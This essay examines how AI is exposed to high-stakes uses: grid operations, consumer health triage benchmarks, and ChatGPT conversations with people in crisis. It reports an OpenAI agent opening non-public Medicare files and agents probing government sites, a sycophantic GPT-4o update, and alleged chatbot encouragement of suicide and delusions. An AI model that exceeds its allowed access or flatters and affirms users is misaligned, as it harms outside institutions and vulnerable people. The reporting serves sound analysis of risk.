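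The office example comes from *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory. Dairyland Power Cooperative built a private generative AI system called VoltWrite, which field inspectors can use through augmented-reality glasses. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California has used generative AI to search its technical documents. Even document search could lead to an injury if a technician follows an out-of-date procedure, though she can check the document before she starts work.

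AI could also cause an outage, less obviously, through bad forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes two machine learning tools used by ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electricity load. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts demand from large customers that can vary their use. Both update every hour and forecast up to a week ahead.

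Suppose the operators expect batteries to supply 3,000 megawatts for two hours after sunset, which takes 6,000 megawatt-hours of stored energy. If the batteries hold only 4,000 megawatt-hours, they will run out after 80 minutes, and the operators will have to find 3,000 megawatts elsewhere or cut off customers. With hourly updates, they might spot the error in time to start other plants. But this use of AI is still high-stakes, even though it involves no chatbot and no AI system operates the equipment.

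Maintenance software can fail in a different way, by raising too many false alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare its false alarms with how often real faults occur. For example, suppose a utility has 10,000 transformers, of which 100 will fail this year. If its software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones, it raises 198 false alarms. Fewer than a third of its 288 alarms are then correct, so crews may start to ignore them, and the other ten transformers fail without warning.

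The guidance includes a fictional case in which a company uses AI to predict generator failures. The only risk it lists from wrong predictions is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, especially if the company has cut back on inspections because it trusts the software. Stewart and colleagues also put predictive maintenance in their lowest consequence category, though they mainly considered what an attacker could do by tampering with the AI. They rated software that locates faults on power lines as more consequential, because errors can delay repairs.

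### Seven hundred requests a day

The clearest example of AI advising grid staff is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which also oversees reliability for much of the western United States. Power companies ask CAISO for permission to take equipment out of service, and its staff check whether the grid can run safely without it. For example, two power lines might each be safe to switch off alone but not on the same day.

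Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day and that reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. CAISO now regularly uses AI agents that analyse over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. Other agents answer questions about procedures and monitor critical outages. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

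Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the software. He reports results on speed, but not how often the agents miss a dangerous request. He describes a conference panel that, when asked about missed events, recommended testing AI against older methods and keeping humans in the loop as a second line of defence.

Whether humans provide that defence depends on which requests they read. If the agents flag 50 requests and the reviewers look closely only at those, nobody will catch a dangerous request among the rest. But reviewers might use the time saved to examine difficult cases more thoroughly. CAISO could test this by adding known dangerous requests to a test version of the system and counting how many get past both the agents and the staff.

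Texas was further behind in using language models for emergencies. In 2025 its grid operator, ERCOT, listed them only as a potential tool for recommending actions such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

### Software that acts by itself

Stewart and colleagues say the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid control. Their main example of success is Entergy Louisiana, which uses AI and smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail so it can replace them beforehand. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes "by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems".

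It is hard to tell how much of this was AI control, because the total combines outages prevented by replacing transformers early, which is maintenance, with those prevented by automatic switching. The company must also have estimated the number, since prevented outages can't be observed. At least one utility is reported to let software act on its network, but the example includes no error rate.

Wildfire prevention has higher stakes. Utilities in places such as California use sensors and AI models to detect dangerous conditions near power lines, and a warning can automatically switch off a line. If the model misses a sparking line, a fire could kill people, while a false alarm could cut power to someone who depends on a ventilator at home. A person can weigh those risks if there is time, but waiting for their decision could allow a fire to start.

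Even if no language model runs on the equipment, small controllers that attract little attention may use other kinds of AI. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern controllers run simple predictive models to detect faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

### Why control uses spread slowly

Operators have good technical reasons to keep newer AI away from controls, including the difficulty of certifying it. A conventional safety controller might close a valve whenever pressure passes a set limit, and an engineer can test it on both sides of that limit. Language models usually include deliberate randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. For power grids, Stewart and colleagues note that there is no standard way to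 test whether AI is safe in all the conditions it might face.

Equipment also stays in service for a long time. Older machines often lack standard data formats, so adding AI may mean replacing hardware that still works. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. Safety is probably only part of the reason institutions change this slowly.

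Response time matters most when AI helps control equipment. A device that has to disconnect a damaged line within a tenth of a second can't rely on a model that usually answers in time but occasionally takes two seconds, whereas a model that helps plan next year's maintenance can run overnight.

Finally, operators often isolate control networks from office networks and the internet. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend sending data out of the control network for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. The AI can then advise staff but can't operate equipment. Reliability standards also limit ERCOT's use of cloud computing, which many other industries rely on for machine learning. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm-analysis tool that avoids the cloud by running its AI model on the operator's own premises, though the model can still make mistakes.

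These limits support the slow-diffusion view better than most of the evidence from medicine or law, because a worker can't get around them by using AI on her phone. ERCOT also says adoption has been slow partly because it is hard to explain how AI systems reach their answers, which is close to the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give.

The limits could loosen, though. Stewart and colleagues describe a design in which a neural network proposes a change to the grid and a conventional calculation checks that the change obeys physical limits. Engineers would then need to trust the check more than the network. The December 2025 guidance is only advice, and regulation is uneven. Stewart and colleagues report that many smaller utilities adopted cloud technology quickly because they face less regulation than large ones, and think the same is likely true of AI.

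### Missing counts

Few surveys ask operators whether AI controls equipment. According to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, a 2024 white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, found that adoption ranges "from minimal to full integration". That range is too wide to estimate exposure from. The Census Bureau's yes-or-no question about AI use doesn't separate control of equipment from office work.

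A better survey would ask operators what equipment AI can operate without approval, how many times it did so last year, and how often staff or a safety system overrode it. Operators could answer from their own records if they followed the advice of CISA and ASD's ACSC to log AI decisions under a separate identity from other machines and users. Without those counts, the lack of any known blackout caused by AI is only weak evidence that using AI to control equipment is safe.

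### Exposure without adoption

An operator can also be exposed to AI it never chose to use, for example through its suppliers. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to demand details of these features and the ability to turn them off, which suggests buyers don't always have either.

One supplier can reach many places at once. Stewart and colleagues report that the metering company Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, with possible uses including voltage control and fault detection. They also warn that AI systems could destabilise a grid by responding in the same way at the same time. If devices in a million homes each cut demand by one kilowatt in the same minute, no single home would notice anything unusual, but total demand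 would fall by 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Data centres also expose grid operators to AI. Their power demand depends on what AI users and systems are doing, and much less on the weather and time of day, which forecasters are used to. A grid operator that used no AI would still have to cope with swings in that demand.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. A survey of an agency's own AI use could miss both events, because outside agents can reach the agency's website even if it hasn't adopted them.

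These incidents don't show that an agent could operate a pump or a power line, which is very different from opening files. The isolated networks that slow AI adoption should also make it harder for an outside agent to reach the controls. Essential services are more exposed through their websites and office systems, where a breach could reveal private records or interrupt payments.

The incidents do weaken the claim that adoption by institutions sets an upper limit on exposure. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks are realised when AI is deployed, "not when it is developed". But an agent given internet access during training or testing can affect outsiders before any customer can use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving it access is a form of deployment. That seems reasonable, but the developer then makes the decision to deploy, and the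 affected institution may know nothing about it. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI, and an agent that exceeds its instructions wouldn't have to wait either.

Slow adoption therefore limits one source of harm, mistakes by AI that operators have connected to their equipment. To estimate exposure to outside agents, researchers would need records from AI developers showing how many agents the developers run with internet access, how long those agents run, and which outside systems they contact.

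## Health, legal and money questions from the public

People can ask a chatbot high-stakes questions without any institution's approval, whereas a power company can keep a chatbot away from its pumps and a bank can choose which systems may approve a loan. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her chest pain needs an ambulance could die of a heart attack if she reads that she has probably strained a muscle and goes to bed. A tenant who asks how long he has to answer an eviction claim could lose his home by relying on a wrong date. Someone who cashes in a pension on a chatbot's advice may be unable to undo it.

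The consumer-exposure view holds only if enough people ask questions like these, get wrong answers and act on them before anyone who knows better sees the answers. Banks have validators who check their models, and lawyers have opponents who look for their mistakes, but the woman with chest pain may have only her own judgement.

### Does it matter that a person decides?

Some people who debate AI safety reply that advice isn't safety-critical as long as a person decides what to do with it. On this view, a language model would be safety-critical if it controlled a surgical robot, because its errors would affect the patient directly, but not if it answered questions from doctors or patients, because it wouldn't make the decision by itself.

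A chatbot can't make anyone follow its advice, and people often ignore or check it. This makes harm from bad advice less likely, but no less severe if it happens. The same is true of a nurse on a telephone helpline. The caller decides whether to go to hospital, but a nurse who tells a man having a heart attack to rest has still made a potentially fatal mistake.

The person's own decision gives less protection if they can't recognise a bad answer. *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024) describes interviews with 17 people who had used language models for health information. They had learned to check answers against other sources, which supports the view that people don't simply obey chatbots. But people with medical knowledge were more likely to notice invented information, while the general public found the answers sufficient for diagnosing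 themselves. Seventeen interviews can't show how common either pattern is. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites an older national assessment in which 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic skills or less.

Researchers at the University of Oxford tested the question more directly, in a randomised study of language models as medical assistants for the public. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that the models excel in medical exams, but that the collaboration fails when real people ask them for advice. This weakens the case for relying on the user as a safeguard. It also makes exam scores a doubtful guide to how well the models help the public, because an exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it. A person seeking advice may leave out the symptom that matters, or get several suggestions and pick the wrong one.

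The article's example of a model with near-perfect exam results is GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing facts, though the tests described below suggest that they often answer without asking for them.

### About a billion health messages a week

Nobody has published a count of dangerous health questions, but we can estimate an upper limit for health messages overall. ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 28% of messages over their whole sample as "practical guidance". This includes tutoring (10.2% of all messages), general how-to advice (8.5%), creative ideas, and a category that combines health with fitness, beauty and self-care. The last two together made up just under 10% of messages, so the health category accounted for at most about 1.7 billion messages a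 week.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) covers a slightly different category, reporting that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare. Five percent of 18 billion weekly messages is 900 million. Because 5% is a minimum, about a billion a week is a reasonable estimate for mid-2025. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users now send as many messages each as users did then, and the 5% still holds, the weekly total would be about 1.5 billion.

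OpenAI wrote of "billions of messages each week" about health. If health messages made up 5% of the total, two billion of them would imply 40 billion messages a week, more than double the figure for July 2025. Weekly users had grown only from 700 million to a little over 800 million, so either use per person had risen very quickly or OpenAI had rounded up by a lot.

Most of these messages are probably not medical in any serious sense. For the health category, Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier examples about shaping eyebrows, losing weight, skincare, cardio fitness and stress, none of which describes a symptom of illness. The category's size is therefore an upper limit on the number of medical questions in it.

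Some medical questions end up in other categories, so the figure isn't an upper limit on all of them. The classifier's instructions put a question about breakthroughs in cancer research under "specific info". A photo of a rash could count as image analysis, and a parent's request to convert a child's dose from milligrams to millilitres as a calculation.

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what people want to know. The study used a language model to sort more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, from January 2026 by purpose. Nearly one in five involved assessing the person's own symptoms or discussing a condition. If the same share applied to a billion ChatGPT messages a week, almost 200 million would be of this kind. Many would be about minor problems such as sore throats, but if even one in a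 hundred concerned an emergency, that would be nearly two million a week. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and Copilot's users may differ from ChatGPT's, so this shows only how a small share of a huge total can still be large.

OpenAI said that one in four of its weekly users, or at least 200 million people, asks about healthcare each week, and that more than 40 million do so each day. According to Healthcare Dive, Microsoft says its products handle 50 million health queries a day, including questions about knee pain and requests to find an open clinic.

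Independent polling supports the general picture but gives lower figures than OpenAI's survey. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, which found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. OpenAI says that three in five had used AI tools for their health in the past three months. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes OpenAI's respondents as ChatGPT users, which probably explains the gap. Such a sample can't represent all adults, so KFF's figure is the better guide.

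KFF also found that, for 41% of users, a major reason for turning to AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. These users make up about 13% of US adults, or more than 30 million people. Many of them were using a chatbot when a wrong answer could delay treatment, though they did not necessarily follow its advice.

### Legal and money questions

There is much less public data on legal and money questions. OpenAI's classifier has no category for either, so its results don't allow a similar estimate. Nobody has published evidence of what share of ChatGPT messages seek advice on the user's own legal or financial trouble. If it were one in a thousand, that would have been 18 million messages a week in mid-2025.

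OpenAI reports one count that involves money, the 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week that users send about health insurance, including questions about prices, claims and coverage. That is about one in ten thousand of all ChatGPT messages, though the count may cover only the United States. Someone who wrongly believes their plan covers an operation could face a ruinous bill. Such questions can also save people money. OpenAI describes a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease whose insurer refused to pay for a treatment his clinician had recommended. He used ChatGPT to find studies and write a review of them, and won his appeal.

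Court records show that members of the public also act on chatbots' legal answers. Nearly 900 of the American cases in Damien Charlotin's database of legal material invented by AI involve people representing themselves. The database would not include people who acted on a wrong answer without going to court.

The argument that people ask high-stakes questions about law and money is therefore convincing, but it depends on a few examples and common sense about what worries people. The volume of health questions is much better established.

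### What "half of emergencies" means

The best-known test of a consumer health chatbot is of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, and three doctors set the right level of urgency for each. The researchers then made 16 versions of each scenario, varying details such as the patient's race, whether the patient had insurance, and whether a companion played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers.

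ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It did well on strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in one asthma scenario it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and still advised waiting. It also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home, according to Hua and colleagues.

epocrates' *ChatGPT under‑triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care when a companion minimised the symptoms. If 5 in 100 answers would have recommended less urgent care without the companion's remark, about 38 in 100 would do so with it. Real patients often have relatives who play down their symptoms, and many patients play them down themselves.

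The 52% figure covers only two illnesses, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the data that the Mount Sinai researchers released. Only four of the 60 scenarios had "go to the emergency department now" as the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each of the four had 16 versions, making 64 answers. Of these, 33 (52%) were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. The calculation excludes the strokes and allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled well.

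Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the same 60 scenarios to six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The original test had made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team changed those rules and rewrote the scenarios as a patient might type them. The table shows how often the models' answers to the four emergencies were less urgent than "go now".

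| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Patient's style | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Patient's style | A letter only | 21% |

The models therefore looked worst in the condition closest to ordinary use. But in every one of those failures, the two language models that rated the answers classed the advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check her blood sugar and ketones, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 answers thought 20 were safe, and disagreed with the original researchers that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

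So the claim that chatbots miss half of all emergencies doesn't hold up, but the replication doesn't show that they are safe. It relied on one doctor's review of a small sample, and the models generated new answers for each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. Across all 60 scenarios in the original format, 82% of the newer models' answers and 80% of ChatGPT Health's were within the range that the original doctors considered acceptable. The rest, about one in five, were too urgent or not urgent enough by those doctors' standard.

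Mount Sinai says that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, but that figure comes from OpenAI and covers health questions in ChatGPT as a whole. When Mount Sinai's study came out in February, the new tool had reached only a small group of early users and was not available in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. Most of the 40 million were using ordinary ChatGPT, which the Mount Sinai team did not test.

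### Models that advise before they ask

CARE-Bench, a test by Hua and colleagues, checks whether chatbots ask questions before giving medical advice, as a clinician normally would when a patient says "I feel dizzy." It contains 500 cases based on real and simulated medical conversations. Each case presents the patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage, the right next step is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care.

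Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 31% to 50% when they saw only the patient's words, and from 47% to 63% when they also got a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four steps. Each F1 score combines how often a model was right when it chose a step with how often it chose that step when it should have. For example, if 51 stages call for urgent care and a model recommends it 80 times, 40 of them correctly, the model is right in 50% of its urgent recommendations and finds 78% of the urgent stages. Its F1 for urgent care is about 61%.

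The models' most common weakness was giving advice before asking for more information. Even with the instruction, they asked for more information in only about a third of the cases where they should have. In one example, a user says only that she feels dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT tells her to lie down and sip water, lists more than a dozen warning signs for which she should call an ambulance, and then asks some questions.

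Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in that reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are more favourable to answers that depend on what the patient finds when she checks, because a doctor's first response is often like that too. The safety of such an answer depends on what the reader does with it, which neither team tested. CARE-Bench also relied heavily on GPT-5.5, which helped to build the cases and classified every model's answers. A public health doctoral candidate and a medical trainee checked the difficult cases, but the scores may still partly reflect GPT-5.5's standard for good triage. Even so, CARE-Bench and the Oxford result together suggest that chatbots still leave patients to work out too much for themselves.

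### What people would have done otherwise

Wrong advice does the most harm when the person would otherwise have got better help. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a relative, or waiting for an office to open. OpenAI reports that seven in ten American health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That is not much more than the 63% that would occur if people asked evenly around the clock, but it means that most people who ask could not have phoned their usual doctor at that moment.

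OpenAI also says that people who live more than 30 minutes' drive from a hospital send over 580,000 health messages a week. That number may be too high, because the company's state-by-state list adds up to about 555,000 for "a sample month". If the monthly label is correct, the weekly figure would be nearer 140,000. Either way, people far from a hospital send only a small share of the health messages, although they may benefit more than most.

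Chatbots sometimes catch errors people would otherwise make. OpenAI describes a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost vision, which her family attributed to tiredness. Her daughter, in San Francisco, entered the symptoms into ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and has since recovered most of the sight in the affected eye. The case shows that a chatbot's advice can be more cautious than that of the people around the patient, but not how often this happens, because OpenAI chose it for a report about the benefits of its product.

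A chatbot could save more people than it harms and still harm many. Suppose 1,000 people with a medical emergency ask a chatbot what to do, and 700 would have gone to hospital without it. If its advice sends 150 of the other 300 to hospital but persuades 50 of the 700 to wait, a net 100 more people get treatment in time, but 50 are worse off than if they had never asked. To learn the real numbers, researchers would have to offer a chatbot to a random half of the people who contact a health service with new symptoms, then follow both groups through their medical records. All 1,000 conversations would count as high-stakes use even if such a trial found a large net benefit, and no survey of hospitals would include them.

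## Conversations with people in crisis

Some ChatGPT users are thinking about killing themselves. User numbers matter more directly here than for any other high-stakes use, because OpenAI has published an estimate of the share of users who show signs of planning suicide.

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) covers three kinds of warning sign. One is possible psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or mania, a state of extreme energy and agitation. The table applies the post's percentages to the 800 million weekly users in October 2025, as The Decoder did, and to the 18 billion messages users sent each week in July 2025.

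| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people. In the first row, the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

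At the same rates, today's 1.2 billion users would include 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Those totals are guesses, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its percentages and warned that they could change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed. OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT responds, which may affect what people tell it. If the rate fell, we wouldn't know whether fewer users were in crisis or fewer were confiding in ChatGPT.

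### Counting something rare

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what these conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and built a system to flag such conversations. According to a footnote to the post, a system sensitive enough to find a useful share of the real cases will also flag some people who are not in crisis. These false flags can easily outnumber the real cases, as with the false alarms about transformers.

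Suppose 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, and the system correctly flags 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or 699 people, it flags 1,499 users in all. That is almost exactly OpenAI's 0.15%, but nearly half of the flagged users are not planning suicide.

Now suppose only 126 of the million are planning suicide, and the system again catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.14% of the rest. It still flags about 1,500 people, although the true number is an eighth of the earlier one. The estimate could also be too low. If the system missed half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.3%, not counting people who never mention their plans.

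These error rates are invented. OpenAI didn't publish the real ones, so outsiders can't tell how far off the 1.2 million might be, or whether OpenAI already corrected for such errors.

The result also depends on the confidence threshold for counting a message. In *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, Orlins describes the complaint that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed after his suicide. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

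### How many people would be in crisis anyway

Even an exact count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's crisis. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and a little over 1% say they made a plan. If 1.3% of people make a plan each year and each is planning suicide for six weeks, 0.15% will be doing so in an average week. The six weeks is a guess, and many people would never tell a chatbot about their plans, but OpenAI's figure is about what we might expect if ChatGPT had no effect.

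The same goes for psychosis. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is only one of the illnesses that can cause psychosis. OpenAI's system found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about one user in 1,400.

The figures could look the same if ChatGPT helped some people and harmed others, so they don't show that it is harmless. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide every week even if the product made no difference. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year, and national death statistics would probably not reveal the change.

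### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him instructions.

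The complaint says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Both may be true, since a message that recommends a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

*OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* (Thubron) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of it. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he had turned to for help had ignored him, and that he had increased his dose of a medication that made him feel worse. If so, he was at serious risk before he used ChatGPT. The conversations could still have made a difference, since a bad answer is probably most dangerous to someone already at risk. Although the chat records can show what ChatGPT told him, they can't show what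 he would have done without it.

Lawyers filed seven more suits in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). Orlins writes that the other three suits allege delusions that led to psychiatric hospital care. The suits accuse OpenAI of releasing the model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or too quick to flatter users and agree with them.

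In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought the state cases together so one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. The order covered 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December. No jury appears to have decided any of them.

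Courts may resolve many of these disputes without deciding whether ChatGPT caused harm. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit about a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT to proceed. But the ruling addressed only whether a similar case in state court should block the federal one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026).

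OpenAI has also asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If judges accept the second argument, the Raines could lose their product liability claim regardless of what the chat records contain.

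Eight US states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They could probably win without proving that the chatbot caused any particular death.

The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of the number of people harmed. All 41 of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concern one attack, and a family that never sees the conversations has no reason to sue.

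### What a trial and patients' records can show

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known experiment on chatbots' emotional effects. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more tended to end up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable with other people.

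But participants chose how long to spend with ChatGPT, and lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it. The trial was also far too small to study crises, because at OpenAI's estimated rate, only one or two of the 981 participants would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week.

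Psychiatrists have described individual patients in much more detail. In one published case, doctors in San Francisco treated a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, and the chatbot had told her she wasn't crazy. But she was also taking stimulants and had gone without sleep, and either can contribute to psychosis.

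Danish psychiatrists searched the records of tens of thousands of psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. In a few dozen cases, chatbot use seemed to have harmed the patient, for example by strengthening delusions. The search probably missed other cases because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, and the records can't show that chatbots caused the harm.

The evidence that chatbots sometimes make delusions worse is fairly strong, because doctors can read the conversations and see the chatbot agreeing with false beliefs. There is much less evidence about how often this happens or whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

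### Three days for one failure, months for another

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy before release, although some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

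ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users helped OpenAI learn quickly from this mistake. They were in effect testing the update, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations that people were happy to share.

That didn't work for the failures alleged in the Raine case. Adam died two weeks before the update came out, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents blame the earlier version of GPT-4o, which they say failed over months of private conversations that nobody was likely to post online. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that on 2 September, a week after the parents sued, OpenAI announced it was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower "thinking" models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026, 21 months after its release, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful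 Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

OpenAI reported that the new default model it announced in October 2025 did better than the GPT-5 model it replaced on a set of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 91% of the new model's answers met the company's standards, up from 77%. OpenAI also reported that clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and 39% fewer in other mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the reductions they found depend partly on who did the rating.

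OpenAI also estimated that its models' failures in real conversations about suicide had fallen by 65%, but didn't give the starting rate. If 2% of answers to the 9 million messages a week had been inadequate, a 65% fall would leave 63,000 inadequate answers every week. If the starting rate was 0.1%, about 3,000 would remain. OpenAI probably reduced the number of bad answers, but it has not shown that fewer people came to harm.

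Much of the later work concerned children. OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, and in January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use the product. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. If the law covers ChatGPT, those reports could provide an annual count of referrals, though not of people in crisis.

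One of the newest lawsuits raises doubts about how well the changes worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the improved model. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years. In January he began asking it about Stoic philosophy. The family alleges that ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism, knew his age, and alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life 23 days before he died. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, the new safeguards failed in the kind of case they were meant for, and a measure that counted only heavy users might have missed him.

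### A surprise to most observers

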